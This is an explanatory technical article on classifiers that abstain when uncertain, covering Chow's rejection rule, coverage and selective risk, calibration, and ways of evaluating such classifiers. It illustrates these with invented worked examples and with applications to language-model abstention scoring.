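# Classifiers that abstain when uncertain: rejection rules, their evaluation, and their use in developing and interpreting models

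## What it means for a classifier to abstain

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", or printed marks into the ten digits. An ordinary classifier gives an answer for every input, including those on which it does barely better than chance. A classifier with a reject option can also give no answer, which the literature calls either abstaining on the input or rejecting it. The case then goes to a person, to another model, or back for a further test.

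The subject goes by several names, including selective classification and machine learning with a reject option. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that a model that answers only when it is confident makes fewer mistakes on the cases it keeps, while people handle only a small share of the work. The drawback is that some of the withheld answers would have been right.

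### From an input to a label, or to no label

Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and then choose a label. A neural network typically ends in one raw number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a network that tells printed fours from nines produces 2.0 for "four" and 0.5 for "nine". The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, and the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.18. The label is the class with the highest probability, here "four". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, treat the output as a predicted class paired with a confidence in it, which is usually that highest probability.

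To abstain, a classifier also needs a confidence score and a rejection threshold. The confidence score can be any number that tends to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The highest class probability is a common choice, but there are many others. The rejection threshold is the confidence below which the system withholds its prediction. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, write the system as a pair (f, g). The classifier f supplies a label for the input x, and the selection function g equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. The system outputs f(x) when g is 1 and abstains when g is 0.

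With a threshold of 0.70, the network above outputs "four". With a threshold of 0.90, it abstains on the same mark, although its label and probabilities have not changed. The effect of a given threshold also depends on the number of classes, since the highest probability is always at least 0.5 with two classes but can be as low as 0.1 with ten.

Whether a case should be rejected depends on the classifier as well as on the input, so "reject" is not a third class alongside "four" and "nine". Hendrickx and colleagues describe the rejector as finding the regions where a particular predictor departs from the true relation between inputs and labels. These regions are different, and usually smaller, for a better predictor.

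### Coverage and selective risk

The table shows invented results for a binary classifier on 1,000 held-out cases, which have known labels and were not used in training. It sorts the cases by confidence into five bands. For each band, the last two columns give the result of accepting that band and every band above it, and rejecting the rest.

| Band | Confidence | Cases | Errors | Error rate within band | Coverage | Selective risk |
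|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 and above | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 50% | 1.0% |
| B | 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 70% | 3.0% |
| C | 0.70 to 0.80 | 150 | 33 | 22.0% | 85% | 6.4% |
| D | 0.55 to 0.70 | 100 | 36 | 36.0% | 95% | 9.5% |
| E | 0.50 to 0.55 | 50 | 24 | 48.0% | 100% | 11.4% |

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier gives a prediction, and the rejection rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions. If the classifier never abstains, it makes 114 errors in 1,000 cases, so its full-coverage accuracy is 88.6% and its error rate is 11.4%. A threshold of 0.70 removes bands D and E, leaving 850 cases with 54 errors, a selective risk of 6.4%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 leaves 700 cases with 21 errors, a selective risk of 3.0%. At 0.95, half the cases remain and selective risk is 1.0%.

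A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, showing every such choice at once. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), a comparison of methods for abstaining networks, notes that reported coverage and selective risk are estimates from a particular test set. This matters most at the confident end, where band A's error rate of 1.0% comes from only five errors. A fresh sample of 500 such cases could easily have contained three or eight.

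The improvement comes with a loss of correct answers, and each successive band loses more of them per error avoided. Rejecting band E avoids 24 errors and discards 26 correct answers. Band D avoids 36 errors and discards 64 correct answers, band C avoids 33 and discards 117, and band B avoids 16 and discards 184, more than eleven for each error avoided. Whether rejecting a band is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention, which the table does not show.

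### Calibration and ranking quality

A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and its ranking quality, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Ranking quality is how well the score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values.

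The invented classifier looks calibrated, as far as five coarse bands can show. It is right on 99% of band A, 92% of B, 78% of C, 64% of D and 52% of E, and each figure lies within its band's confidence range. Squaring every confidence turns 0.95 into about 0.90 and 0.70 into 0.49. The confidences are then no longer calibrated, but the cases stay in the same order, so a threshold of 0.49 rejects the same 150 cases as 0.70 did before and leaves the same 54 errors.

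A classifier can also be calibrated overall but useless for abstaining. If it gave all 1,000 cases a confidence of 0.886, it would be calibrated on them overall, since it is right 88.6% of the time, but any threshold would accept or reject all of them. A perfect ranking would put all 114 errors at the bottom, so rejecting the lowest-ranked 11.4% of the cases would leave no errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used softmax outputs as scores even though other researchers had criticised reading them as probabilities. They argued that a score only has to rank cases to determine which ones to reject. Calibration matters when the threshold is meant as a probability, as in "answer only if the answer is at least 90% likely to be right". An overconfident classifier with that rule will let through more errors than a 90% threshold implies.

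The main finding of Guo and colleagues in 2017 was overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. But Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that modern networks, even without correction, are often better calibrated than the models in this older literature. They add that a classifier whose confidence is calibrated on familiar data can still be confidently wrong when the data change.

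### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A classifier may be at risk of error for two quite different reasons, and the field has a name for abstaining on each.

Ambiguity rejection means abstaining because several classes fit the input. For example, if a smudge nearly closes the open top of a printed four, the mark fits "four" and "nine" about equally well. On a plot of the training data, it would sit where the fours and nines overlap, close to the boundary between the two labels.

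The other reason to abstain is that the input is unlike the training data, which is called novelty rejection. For example, a classifier's boundary might run through the middle of the data for adult patients, while a child's data point lies far off to one side. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that withholds its prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list several sources of such inputs: gaps in the training set, broken sensors, conditions that drift over time, and deliberate attempts to mislead the classifier.

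A threshold on the highest class probability handles the smudged four reasonably well, since the two probabilities will be close together. It may not help with the child, because softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes whatever the input is. A point far from all the training data can also be far from the decision boundary and receive a confidence of 0.97. Many novelty rejectors therefore ignore the class probabilities and measure how close the input is to the training data.

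The two kinds of rejection rest on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain it with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the second and nothing available settles the first. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric. A classifier has this kind of uncertainty when the available features do not determine the label. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic. In a classifier, it comes from limited data or an ill-determined model, and more data could reduce it. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers usually locate epistemic uncertainty in the model's parameters after training.

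Uncertainty about an outcome can be high when uncertainty about its probability is low, and vice versa. In an example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow from Kull and Flach, a weather forecaster may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give a best estimate of 20% but be unsure of it because she has little data.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may make no difference if a system has to answer regardless, but say that it starts to matter when a decision can wait. More training examples of the same sort may help if the uncertainty is epistemic, but not if it is aleatoric. A case rejected for aleatoric uncertainty needs another measurement, or a person who has information the model lacks.

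Ruggieri and Pugnana pair ambiguity rejection with aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection with epistemic uncertainty. The pairing is a good first approximation, but it has exceptions. Hendrickx and colleagues also treat errors as ambiguity when the model is too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight boundary where the true one is curved. Hüllermeier and Waegeman would call that uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from a poor choice of model.

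Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the available features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the data have one feature but separate cleanly when they have two. Similarly, the amount written in words on a cheque would often resolve a smudged four in the digits. Gillis and Trappenberg go further and call the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the features and the type of model.

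### From cheque readers to deep networks

Research on classifiers that abstain began with a problem much like the smudged four. Chow wrote *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957; reprinted in full in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) while working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. A permanent magnet magnetised the character, a read head turned it into an electrical signal, and the recognition system then had to name the character or reject it "if the data are ambiguous". Because of worn printing and noise in the device, the signal seldom matched any ideal character exactly. One simple rule in the paper rejects a character whenever the second-highest score exceeds a set fraction of the highest. Chow also saw that errors differ in their consequences, since reading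 a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine.

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (also in Agrawala's collection), Chow (1970) examined the tradeoff between errors and rejections. In outline, the best rule rejects when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. Rejected characters were rescanned or inspected manually. Chow warns that each rejection seldom prevents one error, because some characters that would have been read correctly are also rejected. He also finds that rejection reduces errors most at first and less as the error rate falls, as in the five bands.

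Over the following decades, researchers added reject options to most standard methods, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv reported that nobody had yet considered the reject option for deep networks. They started with a trained network and looked for a threshold that would keep the error rate below a chosen target. Earlier work on neural networks had required users to set penalties for errors and abstentions, which Geifman and El-Yaniv thought were hard to quantify in many applications, such as when an autopilot disengages.

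In their test on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the network was right on about 93.5% of images when it answered every time. With a target of 2% error, it answered 84.7% of the test images and was wrong on 1.5% of those. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% and was wrong on 0.9% of those.

A threshold on a finished classifier is a post-hoc rejector. A learned rejector is instead a function trained to decide when to reject. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) builds one into the network, which is trained to classify and reject at the same time for a coverage that the user picks in advance. The paper reports lower error than earlier methods at the same coverage. Work on language models makes the same distinction. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares models trained to abstain with models whose abstentions come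 from a separate selection step, and finds that the apparent advantage of training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to withhold them.

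## Deciding what an abstention costs and deriving the rule

Chow's way of choosing a threshold was to put a price on errors and abstentions and make whichever decision has the lower expected cost.

### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c, called the rejection cost. If an error costs a firm £50 and an abstention costs £10, c is 0.2.

Take a single input and write p for the probability of its most likely class. If the classifier answers, it should name that class, since any other label is more likely to be wrong. The answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0, which is 1 − p. Abstaining costs c whatever the true class is. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

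1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c.

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual inputs, and the decision on one input does not change the cost of another. Choosing the option with the lower expected cost for each input therefore minimizes the expected total. This gives Chow's rule, which is to reject when the probability of error exceeds c. The rejection threshold on confidence is therefore 1 − c, and at exactly that threshold, answering and rejecting have the same expected cost. If c is 0.2, the classifier answers when it is at least 80% likely to be right. It is often easier to think of this value of c as treating one error as being as bad as five abstentions.

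In some applications even a correct prediction costs something, so Hendrickx and colleagues assign separate costs to correct predictions, rejections and errors. The rule stays the same, because only the differences between the costs matter. The value of c is the extra cost of a rejection over a correct prediction, divided by the extra cost of an error over a correct prediction. If a correct prediction costs £2, a rejection £12 and an error £52, c is again 10/50, or 0.2.

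In a binary problem where each error costs 1, a rejection cost above 0.5 never leads to a rejection, because choosing the more probable label has an expected cost of at most 0.5. Wegkamp and Yuan (2011) describe the binary rule as picking the smallest of three numbers, which are the probability of error for each of the two labels and the rejection cost. At a rejection cost of zero, the rule always rejects. With ten classes, the probability of error can reach 0.9, so rejection costs between 0.5 and 0.9 can still lead to rejections.

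### The rule applied to the 1,000 cases

The table below gives the total cost of each way of dividing the bands, at four rejection costs. Each total is the number of errors plus c times the number of abstentions.

| Bands accepted | Abstentions | Errors | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 0 | 114 | 114 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| A to D | 50 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 115 |
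| A to C | 150 | 54 | 69 | 84 | 99 | 129 |
| A and B | 300 | 21 | 51 | 81 | 111 | 171 |
| A | 500 | 5 | 55 | 105 | 155 | 255 |

At c = 0.2, accepting only bands A and B gives the lowest total cost, 81. Accepting band C as well raises the total to 84. The difference is small because band C's error rate of 22% is only just above c, so rejecting its 150 cases costs 30 and avoids 33 errors. At c = 0.3, rejecting them costs 45, so accepting band C is better, and the lowest total is 99. At c = 0.5, even band E is worth accepting, since rejecting it costs 25 and avoids 24 errors.

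Accepting a band is therefore as good as rejecting it when the rejection cost c equals the band's error rate. Accepting only A and B is best for any c between 0.08 and 0.22, and accepting only A, B and C is best between 0.22 and 0.36.

A similar argument links errors and rejections in general. Suppose c falls from 0.20 to 0.19. The newly rejected cases are those with an error probability between 19% and 20%, so every 100 extra rejections remove about 20 errors. Chow showed how to calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. This requires no labelled cases, but the probabilities must be correct. If the classifier is overconfident, the calculated error rate will be too low.

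### Errors with different costs

Suppose a false alarm about a tumour costs 1, a missed tumour costs 10 and an abstention costs 0.5. If the probability that the scan shows a tumour is q, answering "tumour" has an expected cost of 1 − q and answering "no tumour" has an expected cost of 10q. To minimise expected cost, the classifier should answer "no tumour" when q is below 0.05, answer "tumour" when q is above 0.5, and abstain in between.

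A single threshold on the highest class probability cannot reproduce this rule. The rule rejects a scan with a 30% chance of a tumour, where the confidence in "no tumour" is 0.70, but accepts a scan with a 60% chance, where the confidence in "tumour" is only 0.60.

The limit on useful rejection costs also rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, the expected cost of either answer when q is 1/11. At a rejection cost of 0.7, for instance, the classifier still abstains when q is between 0.07 and 0.3.

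*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the rule for any number of classes and any table of error costs. Each label has an expected cost, which is the sum of the cost of every possible mistake multiplied by its probability. The lowest expected cost is the input's conditional risk, and the classifier rejects when this exceeds the rejection cost. When all errors cost 1, the conditional risk is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most likely label, and the rule is Chow's.

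### Setting a target instead of a cost

Sometimes nobody can specify a rejection cost. Franc and colleagues give the example of errors and rejections measured in different physical units, with no obvious way to convert between them. Two other formulations set a target instead of a rejection cost.

The bounded-coverage formulation minimizes selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. It suits an office whose staff can review at most 300 of every 1,000 cases. In the running example, the office would accept bands A and B, with a selective risk of 3.0%. The bounded-risk formulation maximizes coverage subject to a maximum selective risk, which suits a contract that allows at most 5% of answers to be wrong. Franc and colleagues call these the bounded-abstention and bounded-improvement models, and credit both to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek.

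They proved that the cost-based, bounded-coverage and bounded-risk problems all have an optimal solution of the same form. It uses the Bayes classifier, which picks the label with the lowest expected cost given the true class probabilities. It accepts every input whose conditional risk is below some threshold, rejects every input above it, and may accept a fixed share of those exactly at the threshold. The three solutions differ only in how the threshold is found.

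Replacing any other classifier with the Bayes classifier leaves coverage unchanged and cannot raise the expected cost of the accepted inputs, so we can assume the system uses it. If the system accepts a risky input while rejecting an equally common but safer one, swapping the two lowers the selective risk at the same coverage. The best selection therefore accepts the safest inputs first and continues until it reaches the target.

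The second step also works for a fixed classifier that is not the Bayes classifier, which is the usual case in practice. It requires only that the inputs be ranked correctly by conditional risk.

A rule may need to accept only a share of the cases at the threshold because several cases can have the same score. Suppose the invented classifier reported only a band for each case, so that all 150 cases in band C had the same score. If the permitted risk is 5%, accepting A and B gives a risk of 3.0%, but adding all of band C raises it to 6.4%. Accepting a random 55% of band C brings the expected risk to about 5% and raises coverage from 70% to about 78%. If the requirement were instead a coverage of 80%, the rule would accept a random two-thirds of band C.

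Franc and colleagues note that this randomising is unnecessary when scores vary continuously, because ties then have zero probability. The cost-based formulation never needs it, since accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost at the threshold. Ties do occur when scores are coarse, as when a small decision tree gives many cases the same probability. With randomising, two patients with identical scores may then get different treatment by chance, and a hospital might reasonably prefer to give up the extra coverage.

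Setting a target instead of a cost still implies a cost. Franc and Prusa's *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* derives an explicit relation between the target risk and the rejection cost. In the example, a system with a permitted risk of 5% accepts some cases from band C, where the error rate is 22%, and rejects others, so it behaves as though c were 0.22. The 5% limit applies to the average over all accepted cases, so the very safe cases in band A allow the system to accept much riskier ones.

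This can give odd results when a classifier is already fairly accurate. With a permitted risk of 12%, the invented classifier would never abstain, because its error rate at full coverage is 11.4%. It would answer even in band E, where it is wrong 48% of the time. A hospital that considers an error five times as bad as an abstention would want the classifier to abstain on those cases, whatever its overall error rate.

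### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule gives the best tradeoff if the class probabilities are exactly right, but in practice they are estimates. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that some estimation errors are harmless, because a score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If every confidence is too high by a similar amount, raising the threshold corrects for this. But Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that a single threshold may not be enough when the errors differ between classes.

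Suppose c is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.80, and a scan classifier overstates the probability of a tumour. Its "tumour" answers with a confidence of 0.85 are right only 75% of the time, while its "no tumour" answers with a confidence of 0.75 are right 85% of the time. A threshold of 0.80 accepts the unreliable answers and rejects the reliable ones. Raising it to 0.90 rejects both groups, and lowering it to 0.70 accepts both. Using separate thresholds, 0.90 for "tumour" and 0.70 for "no tumour", rejects the unreliable answers and accepts the reliable ones.

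Fumera and colleagues therefore give each class its own threshold and compare the confidence with the threshold for the predicted class. They report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds gives at least as high an accuracy on the accepted cases as Chow's single threshold. This follows because the thresholds can all be set equal. Finding better thresholds from limited data is harder. Their method starts with thresholds so low that the classifier rejects nothing. At each step it raises whichever threshold gives the largest gain in accuracy per extra rejection. It stops before the rejection rate passes a chosen limit, and it does not always find the best set of thresholds.

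Fumera and colleagues tested the method on satellite-style sensor data from farmland near Feltwell in England. They used six optical and nine radar measurements to sort pixels into five classes, such as carrots, potatoes and bare soil, with 5,124 pixels for training and 5,820 for testing. With both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network, a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels used to measure accuracy. This favours the method with five adjustable thresholds over the method with one, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would carry over to new pixels.

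Separate thresholds can correct a classifier that overestimates the probability of one class on all inputs, but not one that overestimates it for some kinds of input and underestimates it for others.

### The same rule for language models

The same choice arises when a language model can either answer a question or reply "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, which in Chow's terms sets c at 1, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

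They propose telling the model in the question itself to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper's "penalty 2" is a slip), and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

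This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points less, so an abstention loses 1 − t times as much as an error. The rejection cost of 0.2 in the running example corresponds to t = 0.8 and a penalty of 4 points per error. Accepting bands A and B gives 679 correct answers and 21 errors, for a score of 679 − 84 = 595. Accepting A to C scores 580, accepting A alone scores 475, and never abstaining scores 430. Each score is 1,000 minus five times the corresponding cost (81, 84, 105 and 114), so the order is the same.

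Other papers use the same rule on different scales. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) subtracts t from each of those scores, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer scores 0.15, an error −0.85 and an abstention 0. The paper adds that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

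The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues illustrates that limitation. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and stated the scoring rule with each question. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still overestimated how often they were right. With penalties of 3 and 9 for an error, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

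### Who should set the cost

Every threshold implies a rejection cost, even if nobody chose one. A team that lets its system answer only at 90% confidence has set c at 0.1, so it treats an error as ten times as bad as an abstention. Judging a system by its accuracy over all cases, with abstentions counted as wrong, sets c at 1, while judging it only by its accuracy on accepted cases sets c at 0. With c at 0, band A looks best, and a system that answered only its ten surest cases would look even better.

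Leaving the cost of an abstention unstated can also affect which system a developer adopts. In the same 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. When the question included no scoring rule, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded it. With one point deducted for each error, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that errors fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%, while abstentions rose by about 29 per 100 questions. By Chow's rule, the safeguard was worth having at any rejection cost below about 0.65.

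The developer of a general-purpose model cannot easily choose one penalty for wrong answers that suits everybody. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. In their 2025 paper, they say that a penalty would ideally reflect real harms, but that these depend on the problem, the application and the users. They therefore ask test designers to state a threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A single model might then be best at every stated threshold. If the threshold is unstated, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains can each be better under some scoring rule. In a later paper, they concede that real users seldom state a threshold.

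Training can also build a cost into the system. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training a language model with a fixed penalty for errors gives only one tradeoff between accuracy and coverage. TruthRL, one of the methods it discusses, uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. That threshold would be too low for someone who regards an error as ten times as bad as an abstention. Franc and colleagues similarly object that classifiers trained for one rejection cost need retraining when the cost changes. A threshold applied to a finished classifier can be changed without retraining.

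A classifier with one job is an easier case, because the people responsible for that job can usually describe the consequences of an error and of an abstention. They should set the cost of an abstention, including both a person's time and the delay to the rejected case. They should also check whether that cost stays constant. If reviewers have time for 300 cases, the 301st may cost far more than the first, and a coverage target describes the problem better than a fixed cost.

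A rough estimate of c is often enough. The team can get one by asking how many abstentions it would tolerate to avoid one error. If the answers range from five to ten, c lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and accepting bands A and B has the lowest cost throughout that range. If they range from three to ten, whether to accept band C depends on the answer, so the team has a reason to estimate c more carefully.

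## Measuring a classifier that abstains

If all errors are equally serious, accuracy is enough to summarise a classifier that never abstains. Evaluating one that can abstain takes two numbers, coverage and selective risk, and both change with the rejection threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) separates two tasks that need different measures. A hospital about to use a system needs to know how well it performs at the threshold the hospital will set. A researcher comparing confidence scores wants to know which one best ranks errors below correct predictions, before anyone has chosen a threshold.

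### One system at its chosen threshold

At any threshold, every case falls into one of four groups. These are the counts if the invented classifier accepts bands A and B.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 679 | 21 | 700 |
| Rejected | 207 | 93 | 300 |

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) defines three measures on these counts. One is non-rejected accuracy, the share of accepted predictions that are correct, here 679/700 = 0.97. It equals one minus the selective risk.

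Classification quality is the share of all cases in which the system either accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. Here it is (679 + 93)/1,000 = 0.772.

Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to correct predictions among the rejected cases, divided by the same ratio among all cases. Here it is (93/207)/(114/886), or about 3.49. Equivalently, it is the share of errors that the system rejects (81.6%) divided by the share of correct predictions that it rejects (23.4%).

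The table gives all three measures for each way of dividing the bands.

| Bands accepted | Coverage | Non-rejected accuracy | Classification quality | Rejection quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 100% | 0.886 | 0.886 | 1 (by definition) |
| A to D | 95% | 0.905 | 0.884 | 7.17 |
| A to C | 85% | 0.936 | 0.856 | 5.18 |
| A and B | 70% | 0.970 | 0.772 | 3.49 |
| A | 50% | 0.990 | 0.604 | 2.17 |

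The three measures are highest at different thresholds, and none is highest when the classifier answers only bands A and B, which gives the lowest total cost when c is 0.2. Non-rejected accuracy, which in effect sets c to 0, is highest when the classifier answers only band A. Rejection quality is highest when it rejects only band E, and would be infinite for a system that rejected only one answer, a wrong one, and accepted the other 113 wrong answers. Classification quality is highest when the classifier never abstains.

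This last result comes from a rejection cost built into the measure. Discarding a correct answer lowers classification quality as much as accepting a wrong one, so rejecting a band raises it only if more than half of the band's answers are wrong, which is Chow's rule with c at 0.5. In *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), Condessa and colleagues interpret the measure as the accuracy of an equivalent classifier that never abstains. By that interpretation, abstaining on bands C, D and E makes the invented classifier worse, taking it from 88.6% to 77.2%, even though it lowers the total cost from 114 to 81 for a hospital with c at 0.2.

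Condessa and colleagues agree that a known cost is the ideal measure, and offer theirs for problems where the cost is unknown. Some comparisons can be made without knowing it, as long as an abstention is never worse than an error. If two rejectors for the same classifier reject the same number of cases, the one that accepts more correct predictions is better. If they accept the same number of errors, the one that rejects fewer cases is better. Other comparisons depend on the rejection cost c, but the break-even value is easy to find. Accepting only A and B avoids 93 errors but rejects 300 cases, so it is better than never abstaining whenever c is below 93/300, or 0.31.

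A reader can also recover all four counts from the rejection rate, the non-rejected accuracy and the classification quality. In the example, 70% of cases are accepted and 97% of those are correct, so 67.9% of all cases are both accepted and correct. The remaining 9.3 points of classification quality must be rejected errors. With all four counts, the reader can apply their own rejection cost.

For some tasks, accuracy on the accepted cases is the wrong measure. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, give the example of credit scoring, where it matters how well the model ranks applicants by risk. They measure the probability that, among accepted cases, a random positive (say, a borrower who defaults) has a higher score than a random negative. In their experiments, choosing rejections to raise this probability worked better than existing methods that choose rejections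 to raise accuracy.

### Comparing scores across all thresholds

A curve shows how a score performs at every threshold. *Uncertainty-Based Rejection in Machine Learning* (Barandas, Folgado and colleagues, 2022) describes the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the accepted cases against the rejection rate. It starts at the accuracy with no rejections, 0.886 in the example, and by convention ends at 100% when the classifier rejects everything. The risk-coverage curve contains the same information, with error rate in place of accuracy and coverage in place of rejection rate. Barandas and colleagues point out that an accuracy-rejection curve cannot determine the best rejection rate. With a useful score, accuracy tends to keep rising as the classifier rejects more cases.

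A useful reference for a risk-coverage curve is the best curve possible for the same classifier. This perfect-ordering curve comes from a score that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, so its selective risk is zero until coverage reaches the classifier's accuracy. Beyond that point, the best possible accuracy on accepted inputs is the full-coverage accuracy divided by coverage (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*). For the invented classifier, perfect ordering would give no errors at 70% coverage, where the actual selective risk is 3.0%, and a risk of 6.7% at 95% coverage, where the actual risk is 9.5%. A real score is unlikely to close the gap completely, partly because some labels can't be predicted from the available features.

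To compare many scores, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. To calculate it, one accepts the test cases one at a time, from highest to lowest confidence, records the selective risk after each, and averages these risks. A lower AURC is better. When cases have equal scores, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, takes the expected risk under a random order, so that the result does not depend on their order in the file. By that convention, the AURC of the invented classifier is about 0.030.

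Perfect ordering also has an area, because a classifier with errors must eventually accept them. If the error rate at full coverage is r, the area is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

Geifman and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-100 network with an error rate of 29% at full coverage and about 6% at half coverage. With perfect ordering, the network would have made no errors up to 71% coverage, and the area under its risk-coverage curve would have been 0.048. They subtract this area from the network's AURC to obtain the excess area, or E-AURC. For the invented classifier, the perfect-ordering area is about 0.007 and the E-AURC is about 0.023.

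Another common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for detecting errors. It is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The invented classifier has 886 correct predictions and 114 wrong ones, which make 101,004 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 85,727 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is about 0.849. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ordering has 1. Pugnana and Ruggieri's measure is also an AUROC, but it compares positive cases with negative ones instead of correct predictions with wrong ones.

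These summaries can disagree when the classifiers differ in accuracy. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, prefer AUROC for comparing such models because differences in accuracy distort other measures. The E-AURC was meant to remove this distortion but does not. For example, ranking cases at random gives an E-AURC of about 0.107 for a classifier that is 88.6% accurate, but about 0.049 for one that is 95% accurate.

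But AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't account for how many errors a classifier makes. Suppose one classifier is 60% accurate with an AUROC of 0.9, and another is 95% accurate with an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC ranks the first classifier higher, even though that classifier will usually accept far more wrong predictions.

### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues mainly criticize AURC for depending too heavily on a few confident errors. An error near the top of the confidence ranking raises the selective risk at almost every coverage, and raises it most at low coverage, where the average includes few other cases. For example, one error among the ten most confident cases makes the risk at that point 10%.

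*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) expresses AURC as an error rate in which each error has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. Traub and colleagues propose another measure, AUGRC, in which the weight is G. The table compares the weights.

| Share of cases with lower confidence | Weight of an error in AURC | Weight of an error in AUGRC |
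|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

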